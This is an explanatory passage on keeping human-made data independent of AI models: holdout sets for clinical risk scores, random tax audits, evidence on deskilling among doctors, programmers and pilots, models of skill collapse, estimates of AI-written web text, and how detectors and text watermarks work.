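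The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let k₁ be 1, let k₂(n) be 100/n, and let there be 1,000,000 patients. The total cost is then

n + 100(N − n)/n = n + 100N/n − 100

The first term rises with n and the second falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at n² = 100N, so the best size is 10,000 patients, or 1%. The total cost is then 19,900. It rises to 24,900 with either 5,000 or 20,000 held-out patients, and to 100,900 with either 1,000 or 100,000. Holding out 5,000 patients too few adds 5,000, while 5,000 too many adds only about 1,700. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore advise choosing a size on the high side if in doubt.

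The 1% figure depends on the size of the population, N, because the best size for the holdout set grows with the square root of N. With the same costs, a hospital with 10,000 patients would have to hold out 1,000 of them, or 10%, while a country with 100 million patients could hold out 0.1%. Small hospitals would therefore do better to share a score and a holdout set.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin makes pre-eclampsia less likely but has slight risks of its own, so doctors give it only to women at higher risk. They assume a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, aspirin for the 10% of women with the highest scores, and an update every five years. N is then 400,000 pregnancies.

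Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best holdout size in two ways. The first method assumes that the score improves with more data along a simple curve, and gives 10,271 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. The second makes fewer assumptions about the curve and gives 13,313 women, or 3.3%. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over the five years is almost the same for both sizes, at 8,172 and 8,164. The original patient data were not public, so they estimated the curve from synthetic data that resembled the originals. The example shows how to do the calculation and roughly how large the answer might be, but a health service would need its own data before choosing a size.

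### Trials, silent running and statistical adjustment

Other methods can also separate a score's influence from the underlying risk:

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random holdout set | Doctors don't apply what they have learned from the score to held-out patients | Some patients go without the score before every update |
| Cluster-randomised trial, in which some hospitals use the score and others don't | The hospitals without the score resemble the rest | More patients for the same precision, often years of work, and different care in different places |
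| Staggered introduction, in which hospitals start at randomly chosen times | Analysts can separate the score's effect from other changes over time | Some hospitals wait, and no comparison group remains once all have started |
| Silent running, in which the model makes predictions that nobody sees | No prediction reaches anyone who could act on it | Every patient goes without the score during the test, and the results go out of date |
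| Causal adjustment of observed data | The records contain every treatment and every important reason for it | Detailed record-keeping and expert analysis, but nobody loses the score |

The first assumption in the table can easily fail. A doctor who has used a score for years may have learned which patients it flags, and may use that knowledge when treating held-out patients. Randomising whole hospitals or teams reduces this problem, because the same doctor doesn't switch between patients with and without scores. But patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other. If 10,000 patients come from ten hospitals of equal size and only 1% of the variation in outcomes is between hospitals, the estimate of average risk is about as precise as one from 900 patients chosen independently.

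Chislett and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Wales that introduced a score for emergency hospital admissions, much like Scotland's, into general practice in stages. The trial measured the score's effects on patients and on the use of services. Such a trial shows whether the score helps, which silent running cannot do. The radiotherapy model would have passed a silent test, because its predictions were accurate and the harm came from acting on them.

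Causal adjustment uses existing records to estimate what would have happened without treatment. Suppose 100 similar patients had high scores and doctors treated 80 of them. One technique, inverse probability weighting, counts each of the 20 untreated patients five times, so that they represent all 100. If six of the 20 fell ill, the estimated risk without treatment is 30%. But if doctors left those 20 untreated because they looked healthier, and nobody recorded this, the true risk without treatment for the whole group would be higher. And if doctors treated everyone above a certain score, there are no untreated patients above that score to count.

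Chislett and colleagues think no part of the health care system yet keeps good enough records for this method. They write mainly about Britain, and intensive care units elsewhere may come closer because they record so much. The method does have an advantage over a holdout set because it can estimate what would happen under a particular treatment. In the ECMO example, a holdout set would show how many transplant patients survive when their doctors decide without the model. If those doctors rarely offer ECMO either, the holdout set would not show how many patients ECMO could save. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment, ideally trained on data from randomised trials of those treatments.

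*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests a less demanding, partial remedy in which the retrained model receives the earlier prediction as an additional input. Results varied widely depending on the rule that turned predictions into decisions, and the paper warns against deploying such models naively.

### Scotland's SPARRA score

SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) predicts whether a person will need emergency hospital care within a year. Public Health Scotland calculates the scores every month for about 80% of residents. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and arrange extra care. GPs have used version 3 since 2012–13.

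In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024), Liley, Bohner and colleagues describe version 4, which they trained on the records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. It is better than version 3 at finding people at risk. Of the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, about 4,000 more in version 4's group went on to have an emergency admission. But GPs all over Scotland could see version 3's scores throughout those years, so the scores could have influenced the outcomes in the training data, and there was no unaffected group for comparison.

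Version 4 therefore estimates the risk that remains after GPs have acted on version 3. Strictly, a GP should act on version 3 first and then on version 4. Liley and colleagues consider this impractical and propose showing GPs whichever score is higher. If version 3 gives a patient a 40% risk and version 4 gives 20%, perhaps because extra care has kept similar patients out of hospital, the GP sees 40%. In their tests, this rule made the predictions slightly less accurate and less well calibrated.

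The rule stops version 4 from hiding a risk that version 3 had found, and it doesn't withhold a score from anyone. But it can't lower a score when a patient's risk has fallen, for example because a new treatment has become standard. It also keeps version 3, a model from 2012, in use indefinitely, and a version 5 would need the same safeguard using both earlier versions. Version 4 will soon replace version 3 across Scotland, according to the developers' project page, Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*. If GPs then see only version 4, it can again hide risks that version 3 would have shown.

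Another of Liley and colleagues' tests suggests that Scotland could update its score infrequently. They trained a model on data up to May 2014 and found no significant loss of accuracy when it scored people at later dates up to May 2017. GPs were using version 3 throughout, so this test can't show how well the model predicts risk under care without a score. It does suggest that the underlying patterns changed slowly, in which case a holdout set would be needed only once every few years.

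### Is a holdout set fair to the patients in it?

If a score helps doctors, those without it will sometimes make worse decisions. Doctors normally justify a randomised trial by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues point out that this justification is missing once a score has been shown to help. There is also no reason to use a score that has no benefit.

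Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout set limits the harm to a small group, while an inaccurate score harms everyone who receives one. By their figures, 2.2% to 2.35% of women would develop pre-eclampsia without the score, compared with about 2.04% with it. Holding out 10,271 women would therefore lead to roughly 15 to 30 extra cases over five years, while the score would prevent roughly 600 to 1,200 cases among the others.

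This comparison makes the holdout set look better than it should, because the realistic alternative is an old or naively updated score, which might still prevent many of those cases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not estimate the difference between a holdout set and such a score for pre-eclampsia. In their simulation, naive updating performed far worse over time than a holdout set, but they built the simulation on much the same assumptions as the theory. Their reply is therefore strongest when a health service has evidence that its score helps patients, that risks are changing, and that doctors' responses are distorting the records.

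Held-out patients also go without the score now, while the benefit of a better version goes to later patients. Random selection at least avoids placing the burden on any particular group. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a score trained on them may work badly for groups that rarely volunteer. Chislett and colleagues conclude that a representative holdout set must be chosen without individual consent, and they warn that this could damage trust in the health service. A service could announce the scheme and give a score to anyone who asks for one. If few people asked, the bias would be small.

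Holding patients out is unacceptable when going without a score could quickly cause serious harm. Chislett and colleagues give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. They think a holdout set would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with volunteers, because a patient could die if an alert is missed and the patients are too ill to give meaningful consent. They find a holdout set easier to defend for SPARRA, because the predicted admission may be months away and the score is only a small part of a GP's decision. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add the examples of tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections, which are not life-threatening and which doctors can often identify without a score.

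When withholding a score would put people at risk, a wrong score often would too. The best time to randomise the use of a sepsis model is before its general introduction, when nobody yet knows whether it helps. Hospitals could introduce it in stages and keep detailed records of treatment from the start, so that researchers have the data they need for causal adjustment later.

### Random tax audits

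Governments already burden randomly chosen people to keep a selection model accurate. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses formulas to find tax returns that are likely to contain errors. Audits of those returns reveal little about returns the formulas don't select, so the IRS also audits a random sample through its National Research Program. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), which represents taxpayers within the IRS, accepts that these audits improve the formulas and help estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It objects that even honest taxpayers serve as "guinea pigs" and may lose time, money and peace of mind. Their burden is arguably heavier than that of a patient who receives ordinary care without a score, and the IRS doesn't ask for their consent.

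According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the IRS now uses AI to choose the sample of tax returns it audits. The number of these audits fell from about 14,200 for tax year 2015 to 4,000 for 2017, and the IRS gave up its traditional random sampling after tax year 2019. For 2021 it drew two samples. For the first, AI models helped sort all returns into subgroups, and the IRS chose 1,500 at random from within these. The second consisted of 2,500 returns that the models predicted would yield large tax changes.

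Only the first sample can serve as a holdout set. Every return had some chance of being selected for it, so analysts can correct for the uneven sampling. If the IRS audits one in 1,000 ordinary returns and one in 100 unusual ones, each audited ordinary return counts 1,000 times and each audited unusual return counts 100 times. Analysts can use the second sample to check whether the returns that the models flag contain errors, but not to find the errors that the models miss. GAO reports that by August 2025, the IRS had documented how its models choose returns but had paused work on a process for validating the models.

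The smaller sample has made some estimates less certain. The number of sampled returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for working people on low incomes, has fallen from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500. The results also take years to arrive. The IRS based its projections of unpaid tax for 2021 and 2022 largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

A health service could adapt the first sample's design by holding out a larger share of the patients whose scores are least certain, and a smaller share of those for whom going without a score is riskier. Developers could still train the new score to reflect the whole population, as long as every patient had some known chance of selection and they weighted the records accordingly. If the service exempted a group completely, such as the most seriously ill, it would need another way to measure that group's risk.

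## Can expert practice survive when AI does the routine work?

Holdout sets and blind first readings rely on people who can work without the model. If these people lose their skill, their records will still be independent of the model but less accurate.

Less accurate labels make it harder to tell models apart. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 5 percentage points more often than another, and the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to either model's. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the measured difference is 4 points. If 20% are wrong, it is 3 points, and a developer needs roughly twice as many cases to detect it as with 10% wrong.

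Lovett (2026) similarly argues in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* that people who check an AI model's work need deep knowledge of the field, which they traditionally gained by doing the work that the model now does. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued in 1983 that automation increases the need for human skill while reducing the chances to develop it.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

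Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of unaided practice. Someone who relies on AI from the start of their training may never acquire the ability at all. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls this "never-skilling". A profession can also run short of experts because employers have stopped hiring beginners, even if all its current members are well trained.

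Each problem needs its own remedy. A radiologist who has become rusty after 20 years may only need regular practice, while a trainee needs teaching and enough suitable cases. Neither remedy helps a profession that has no trainees.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

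Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before the system's introduction with the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience.

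In examinations done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

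Several objections concern other changes over the same period. Venet Osmani points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. But these figures cover only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less. However, the suspension could also have changed which patients came, in ways that adjusting for age and sex would not account for.

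Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who searches less carefully produces worse records whatever the reason, but a changed habit is probably easier to reverse than a lost skill.

Other results in the study fit poorly with a general loss of skill. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was 0.062 before and 0.063 after. The study lacked data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.

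With the AI system switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the original 28.4%, although this difference could be due to chance. If deskilling explains the drop, the doctors had become worse with AI than they used to be without it. A change in the patients would explain both lower rates more simply.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare doctors with and without AI will exaggerate AI's benefit. This loss of skill could distort a holdout set in the same way. In a later reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials.

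*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after the clinics had removed it. Pedersen and colleagues counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory tests.

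| Doctors and measure | Without AI, before its introduction | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors in Poland, adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced doctors in Norway, polyps of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors in Norway, polyps of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced.

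The trial therefore neither confirms nor refutes the Polish result. When the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their measure also leaves out the smallest growths, where the Polish doctors' detection may have fallen the most.

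The trial could also have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. By then, the inexperienced group had been in the study for nearly two years on average, so growing experience could have hidden a loss.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which included more doctors, is more reassuring. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study followed 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors with high initial detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates stayed about the same. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer more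 than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that AI may draw their attention to trivial growths. The study did not randomise patients, so unmeasured differences between them could be responsible. If the letter is right, a hospital that kept only AI-assisted records would have fewer examples of invasive cancers.

None of these studies shows a lasting loss of skill. The Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance wherever AI comes into routine use, but it is not strong enough to predict how much skill doctors in general will lose.

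### Programmers who learned with AI

Evidence from experienced doctors cannot show what happens to people who learn with AI from the start. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studies this question among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and competition. Nothing there effectively stops them from using AI. Yao links some of them to two contests whose supervised finals prohibit AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics.

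Yao could not observe AI use, so he inferred it from practice records. He treated solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem and making fewer quick corrections as signs of AI use. Among users who had not reached either contest, those who showed this pattern more strongly improved less after ChatGPT's release. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached one of the contests, the association was smaller and not statistically significant.

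At the ICPC finals, a larger shift towards AI-like practice was even associated with higher team scores (p = 0.055) among participants who had started competing after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot launched in 2021. Yao's explanation is that some people let AI do the exercises while others use it to understand them. The practice records of both groups look alike, but the qualifying rounds remove most of those who cannot program without AI.

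All of this evidence is indirect, because skilled programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, whether or not they use AI. Yao also cannot tell whether the contests merely select people who would have learned anyway or make people practise because they expect an unaided test. A medical school that introduced such a test would identify capable graduates either way, but it would produce more of them only if the test made students practise.

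Randomised experiments that Yao reviews give firmer evidence that the form of AI help matters. In a study of high-school mathematics, a standard ChatGPT interface raised pupils' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades in exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without this loss. In another experiment, patent lawyers worked with AI for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers did better than the control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly.

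### How a whole profession could get stuck

Losses like these could reinforce each other. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, describe a population in which each person either works alone or uses AI. In the simplest version, the two choices pay

working alone: b_h × s

using AI: b_a − c × x

Here s is a person's skill and x is the share of people who use AI. The constants b_h and b_a set the payoffs from working alone and working with AI, and c measures how much value AI-assisted work loses as more people produce similar work. Skill rises towards 1 while a person works alone and falls towards a minimum, η, while they use AI. People tend to copy those with higher payoffs.

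Once skills have adjusted, the average skill is 1 − (1 − η)x. If the people who work alone have about average skill, the advantage of using AI is

b_a − b_h + Γx, where Γ = b_h(1 − η) − c

If Γ is positive, every additional AI user makes AI more attractive to the others, because the loss of skill lowers the value of working alone faster than crowding lowers the value of AI. When people change their way of working only by copying others, two stable states exist if

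b_h × η + c < b_a < b_h

In one state everyone works alone with full skill, and in the other everyone uses AI and has only the minimum skill. For example, let b_h be 1, b_a 0.6, c 0.25 and η 0. Each person then earns 1 if everyone works alone with full skill, but 0.35 if everyone uses AI. Nobody wants to switch back from AI, because a person without skill would at first earn nothing alone. If people also switch at random at a rate m, two stable states are possible only if Γ is greater than 8m.

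Retained practice removes this trap by raising η. In the example, the trap disappears once AI users keep more than 35% of full skill, and everyone then ends up working alone. If AI had a higher payoff, users would have to keep more skill to remove the trap. If they keep more than about three-quarters of full skill, two stable states are impossible at any value of b_a. Everyone will still use AI if its payoff is high enough, but their skill will never fall below η, and they will go back to working alone if AI becomes less useful.

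The simple version overstates the danger, because people who have worked alone for a long time are more skilled than average. Frigerio and colleagues take this into account with ρ, the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people switch between ways of working. Two stable states then require

b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

If the two speeds are equal, ρ is 1. With b_h and c as in the example, keeping about half of full skill, instead of about three-quarters, is then enough to rule out two stable states at every value of b_a. But when people rarely switch, the population divides into highly skilled people who work alone and others who depend on AI.

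These results depend on the assumptions that using AI always erodes skill, that practice always restores it, and that AI's performance stays the same. Frigerio and colleagues did not fit the model to any profession. In medicine the crowding term may hardly matter, because a correct diagnosis is just as valuable when other doctors make the same one. Without that term, the trap becomes larger. The model also implies that if using AI has a higher payoff than the best unaided work and Γ is positive, everyone ends up using AI. People would then keep practising only if their AI-assisted work included practice or someone required them to.

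Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model shared knowledge instead of individual skill. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), an appraisal of their model with the same main title as Lovett's paper, explains the mechanism. When people work something out for themselves, they learn what to do in their own case and add a little to general knowledge. A doctor who investigates a puzzling illness, for instance, helps the patient and may publish the case. If an AI agent gives the doctor the answer, the patient still benefits, but nobody adds to what the profession knows.

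General knowledge makes specific knowledge more useful, so a loss of general knowledge can reinforce itself until little remains. This happens if people sharply reduce their own effort when AI is available. Over some range of accuracy, more accurate AI can then leave people worse off, because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better answers.

The collapse depends on the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, which the appraisal disputes. That assumption is already hard to defend in mathematics, where AI systems find proofs that a computer can check. It is more plausible for knowledge that comes from examining patients. The appraisal also objects that nobody has measured how much people reduce their effort, and that the original paper's remedy is politically infeasible. It instead recommends better ways of collecting validated human knowledge. These would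 preserve what people find out, but they can't replace investigations that nobody carries out.

### Where the next experts come from

Both models leave out how people enter a profession. Lovett argues that employers have good reasons to stop training beginners even if every employer will need experts later. Suppose training a beginner costs a firm $100,000 more than the beginner's work is worth, and an additional expert is worth $400,000 to the profession, spread equally over 20 firms. The firm that trains the beginner gains only $20,000 of that, so it does better to let AI do the junior work and hire experts whom others have trained. If every firm does this, there will eventually be no experts to hire.

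The shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose it takes ten years to become an expert, and experts then work for 30 years. If employers start hiring half as many beginners today, the number of experts doesn't change for ten years. It is down by a sixth after 20 years and by half after 40. Restoring hiring would take another ten years to have any effect.

Lovett presents this as a prediction. He cites labour-market studies showing cuts to entry-level jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, but employers may have other reasons for these cuts. He expects the problem in occupations where AI takes over the tasks beginners used to learn from and schools cannot easily teach the same skills. Nurses and builders are less exposed because they learn through physical work.

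Trainees can also lose chances to practise without losing their jobs. Yao describes research on robotic surgery, where the expert surgeon controlled the operation from a console and needed less help from the trainee. The approved ways of learning stopped working, and only some trainees found other ways to learn.

### Ways to keep people in practice

Proposals for preserving skill range from an occasional session without AI to a permanent group of experts:

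| Proposal | How it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled unaided sessions | The AI system switches off on randomly chosen days, and staff do their normal work | Patients lose the AI's help on those days |
| Rotation | Staff spend several months in a unit without AI, then return to one that uses it | Skills may fade again between rotations |
| Protected trainee caseloads | Each trainee handles a fixed number of ordinary cases before using AI, with a supervisor checking the results | Supervisors have less time for other work |
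| Periodic unaided assessment | Staff analyse a standard set of recorded cases without AI every year | They may prepare for the test and neglect practice |
| Reference panel | A group of practising experts labels a random sample of cases without AI | A small group may share the same blind spots |

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled sessions without AI, in real work or simulation. They also want hospitals to separately track performance with and without AI. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend such sessions for trainees, along with structured tests of competence.

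If hospitals choose the unaided days at random and save the results, those days also provide independent data. But they may not be enough to preserve skill. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. If the fall in their detection rate was deskilling, that much unaided work did not prevent it. No study has yet established how much practice people need.

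Trainees need ordinary cases as well as difficult ones. If an AI system handles all the scans that look normal, a trainee sees only the rest and may never learn how much healthy people vary. Rules for a protected caseload should therefore specify the mix of cases as well as their number.

Routine records are usually too sparse to test one person's skill. Detecting a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after it. That is more than all 19 Polish doctors together performed without AI. A set of recorded examinations with known growths makes a much more precise test because every doctor sees the same cases, but it doesn't show whether they search as carefully in routine work.

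Labelling cases for a reference panel can also give experts practice. If a panel of 50 experts labels 5,000 cases a year and three of them read each case, each expert reads an average of 300 cases a year unaided. The panel needs new members before the old ones retire, and its members should take the same unaided assessments as everyone else.

Frigerio and colleagues' model suggests why a hospital might want both rotation and a panel. If people switch often between working alone and working with AI, they all have similar, moderate skill. If the same few people always work alone, they keep full skill and the rest depend on AI, though average skill can be the same in both cases. A developer who needs accurate labels would prefer the small group with full skill, while a hospital preparing for a computer failure needs moderate skill in every department.

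### What airline pilots practise

Aviation has dealt with automation for much longer. US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in their type of aircraft in the past 90 days, in a simulator if necessary. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots to fly by hand in situations such as slow flight and a loss of reliable airspeed readings. For everyday flights, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encourages manual flying but sets no minimum number of hours. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

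Margondai and colleagues consider aviation the best-established example of how automation affects skill, and cite a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues that tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble working out their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

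In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann found that manual control can decline too. They asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

Neither study tested whether the rules work, and long-haul pilots differ from short-haul pilots in more than their practice. The findings do support requiring recent practice rather than relying on years of experience. They also suggest that practice should include the thinking that automation normally does. In colonoscopy, that means searching for growths and deciding what they are, as well as handling the camera. A rule that only counts examinations could fail to ensure this practice, just as three landings are weak evidence that a pilot would notice a failed instrument.

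### Which skills can safely lapse?

People have given up many skills without harm. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation", because a doctor who spends less time searching for growths can spend more time exposing the whole intestine and choosing the right treatment. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when AI is absent or wrong.

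Evidence on older tools supports them. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite a meta-analysis of more than 400,000 older adults in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although this may be because healthier people use more technology. Margondai and colleagues add that AI may differ because it also takes over reasoning and writing, but they treat this as an open question.

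A profession could decide case by case which skills its members should keep practising. One test is whether anything other than the skill itself can reveal errors. A laboratory can confirm that a growth removed by a doctor was an adenoma, but it cannot find an adenoma the doctor overlooked. A second examination can, if whoever performs it can detect what the first doctor missed.

Another test is to randomly assign staff to continue or stop unaided practice, then compare how often each group catches known AI errors inserted into recorded cases after a year. If the rates are equal, the practice may be unnecessary for checking the AI. The test should include rare cases. Budzyń and colleagues agree with critics that the loss could be larger for sessile serrated lesions, a harder-to-spot type of growth that their study did not count.

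How quickly people can relearn the skill also matters. If staff can recover it within a week, a hospital can let it lapse and retrain them when necessary. If recovery takes years, or if they would need the skill within minutes of an AI failure, some of them have to stay in practice.

Lovett accepts that his argument about supervising AI would no longer apply in its present form if AI became reliable enough to work without oversight. A profession that expects this can run these tests while it still has enough skilled people to take part and to train others if the skill proves necessary.

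## How can human-made text and images be identified, archived and shared?

Work that people did without AI is useful to developers only if they can recognise it. Nobody can do this reliably by examining a finished text or photograph. The best evidence is a copy stored before generative AI became common or, for new material, a record kept while the work was under way.

### How much of the web is AI-written

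Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies publicly accessible web pages about once a month. They randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls made between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page with Open Pangram, a detector whose scale runs from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted pages that scored at least 0.2, so the count includes pages that a person wrote and an AI substantially edited.

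In the July 2026 sample, 10% of all pages showed signs of AI authorship. Many of the sampled pages were published before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Among pages published after that date, the share was 35%.

This second figure is less certain than the first. According to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study, only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl have a publication date in their code. The 35% therefore comes from at most about 1,500 pages, and dated pages may differ from the rest of the web. Sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented too.

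The detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, and most of these were probably false alarms. Pew does not report how many AI-written pages it misses, although the true share depends on this. If the detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, a flagged share of 35% implies a true share of

(0.35 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 38%

If it catches only 70%, the true share is about 49%.

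Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the open one on 96% of them. But both detectors rate most pages as human, so by Pew's figures they would have agreed on about 90% by chance. If they flagged similar numbers of pages, roughly half of the pages flagged by either detector were flagged by only one. Both detectors show the upward trend, but a verdict on a single page is weak evidence.

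Other estimates range from about a third to a half. Pew cites a study by Dolezal and colleagues that used the Internet Archive and found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article from July 2026 about AI companies buying old books, quotes a figure from Stanford's AI Index of 51.72% for content published since early 2025.

In 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Only about five of the 669 .gov pages showed these signs, and all of those could be false positives. Government sites may therefore be a good source of human text, but they cover few subjects and use one style of writing.

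### What a detector leaves behind

To build a statistical detector, developers collect texts written by people and by language models, often on the same subjects, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier learns small differences in vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure. Readers can see some of these differences themselves. For example, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent on the web as in 2023.

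A high score shows that a text resembles model output, which is only indirect evidence about who wrote it. Writing by people who pick up a chatbot's phrases will look more like AI output, and a user can ask a chatbot for a plainer style, which may lower the score.

Even a good detector leaves some AI text in the collection. Suppose 35% of a developer's 10,000 new pages are AI-written, and the detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text. It accepts 350 of the 3,500 AI-written pages and 6,175 of the 6,500 human ones, so 5.4% of the 6,525 accepted pages are AI-written.

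The share of AI text left after filtering depends heavily on the share in the original collection. The same detector leaves about 1% AI text in a collection that was 10% AI-written, but about 30% in one that was 80% AI-written. A developer who tests a filter on one year's web pages therefore can't assume it will work as well on the next year's.

Adding a second detector with the same error rates would reduce the 5.4% to 0.6% if the two made unrelated mistakes. It would also discard almost twice as many human pages. But both detectors are likely to miss the same lightly edited texts, so the reduction would be smaller.

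False alarms matter too, because they may fall mainly on particular groups. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. Newer detectors are much better, but a detector with a low average false-alarm rate can still have a high rate for some writers. A filter with this fault would remove their writing from the training data. As with the Perspective filter, the remaining text would be partly circular.

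### Watermarks in AI output

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI system adds to its own output. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known method for text in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers notice little, because most sentences can continue in several ways. Anyone with the key can repeat the division for every token and count the green ones.

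In 200 tokens of human text, about 100 will be green. The chance of finding 140 or more is below one in 100 million, so such a count is strong evidence that the watermarked model wrote the text. If someone rewrites the text so that the pattern survives in only half of it, the expected count drops to 120, which human text reaches about once in 350 cases. A developer who discarded every text with 120 or more green tokens would lose nearly 3,000 out of a million human-written texts.

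A missing watermark does not prove that a person wrote the text. The writer may have used a model that adds no watermark, such as one running on their own computer, or a model whose key the developer doesn't have. Paraphrasing or translation may have removed the watermark. A short or predictable text, such as a list of capital cities, leaves the model too few choices to embed one.

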